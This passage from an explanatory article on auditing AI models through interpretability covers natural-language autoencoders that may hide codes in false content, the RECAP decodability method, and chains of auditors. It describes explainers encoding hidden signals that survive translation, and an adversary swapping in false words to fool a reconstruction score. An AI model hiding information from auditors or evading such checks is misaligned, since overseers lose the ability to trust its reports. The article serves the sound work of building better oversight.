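Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little evidence of hidden codes in their much larger autoencoders. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French worsened reconstruction only slightly. These tests would detect a code that depends on wording or order. But a code that uses the false content itself, such as naming the wrong king to signal a type of text, could survive translation because the French version names the same king. So the two findings are compatible, though Dingeto's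 codes come from a toy setting and may be rarer in large models.

### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy is to leave the reader alone and change the model whose activations it describes. The method, RECAP, adds small linear heads that must predict chosen facts from the activations while the model trains:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × loss of the heads.

Decodability supervision trains the model to keep externally supplied facts, such as which content words occurred in the text, easy to decode. To guard against co-adaptation, Dingeto measured success only with fresh probes that played no part in training. This precaution mattered because, with 512 rare target words, one version of the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", while the fresh probe could decode nothing. Reweighting the loss so that present words counted as much as absent ones solved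 the problem.

On the template texts, new autoencoders then described the chosen facts correctly almost always, and the codes disappeared. The table shows results on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The ranking score is the chance that a fresh probe rates a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in the description that were in the text | 0.06 | 0.44 |
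| Probe's ranking score | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Ranking score after an adversary edits the description | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Ranking score for words outside the chosen set | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The adversary replaced a true word with a false one, picking the replacement that best preserved the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the score penalty for using a false word, so anyone relying on that score would have noticed little. The probe reads the activation, which the adversary could not edit.

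More than half the words in the RECAP descriptions were still wrong, so the probe is the better source. But the probe covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and the model has to be trained with the heads, so the method can't repair a finished model. A probe also doesn't stay valid if the model keeps learning. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the model, and a simple linear correction restored the probes without new labels.

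The most important limit, which affected Elton's score, is that a fact can be stored and readable without influencing the output. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003. For a jointly trained explainer, decodability supervision could keep the colour count readable inside the extractor, but an auditor would still have to swap the count to learn whether the extractor uses it.

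### Where the chain can stop

The regress can end if each auditor is much smaller than the model it checks. If every auditor had a tenth as many weights as the model before it, a chain that began with seven billion weights would reach 70 after eight steps, and a person can examine 70 weights. Natural-language autoencoders don't help here, since each half is about as complex as the model it describes. A linear probe does shrink the problem, and an auditor can test it on examples with known answers, as with the learned evaluator EVAL-X. But a smaller auditor usually checks less. A probe can confirm that the extractor stores the count, but not the more important claim that the count controls the choice.

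Premise 4 doesn't apply to a check with no trained parts, such as activation patching, which only reruns the network with some of its internal numbers replaced. A learned tool may suggest which numbers to replace, but the test doesn't rely on that tool being right. If the suggestion is wrong, replacing those numbers usually won't have the predicted effect. The Russian replies were investigated in the same way, with a search of the training data providing evidence for a suspicion that came from a black box.

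Formal proof would go further. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, in which a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. A good explanation makes the proof shorter. Suppose every graph has 100 nodes, each red or blue. There are about 10³⁰ ways to colour them, too many to test one by one. If the weights show that the extractor's choice depends only on the number of red nodes, 101 cases cover them all. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, so this is currently an option only for small explainers.

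The claim can also be made narrow enough to fail a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and causal, giving the steps from input to output rather than a correlation. "Replacing the internal bone-spur value with one from a healthy knee lowers this grade by at least one" meets both requirements, and one experiment could refute it, whereas "The model considered the overall condition of the joint" meets neither. They also want explanations to be hard to vary. If the colour-count account fails on large graphs, adding "except when there are more than 80 nodes" makes it fit the data again but removes much of its value. Their measure subtracts an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, so an exception raises the score only if it improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

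In their view, tests can refute an explanation but never prove it true, so an audit ends with a claim that has survived serious attempts to refute it. How many attempts are enough depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital may need to know that a scanner mark can't change a grade unnoticed, but it doesn't need an account of every activation in its X-ray network. To test the mark's influence, the auditor can swap the activations that respond to it between two knee X-rays and see whether the grade or the reported findings change.
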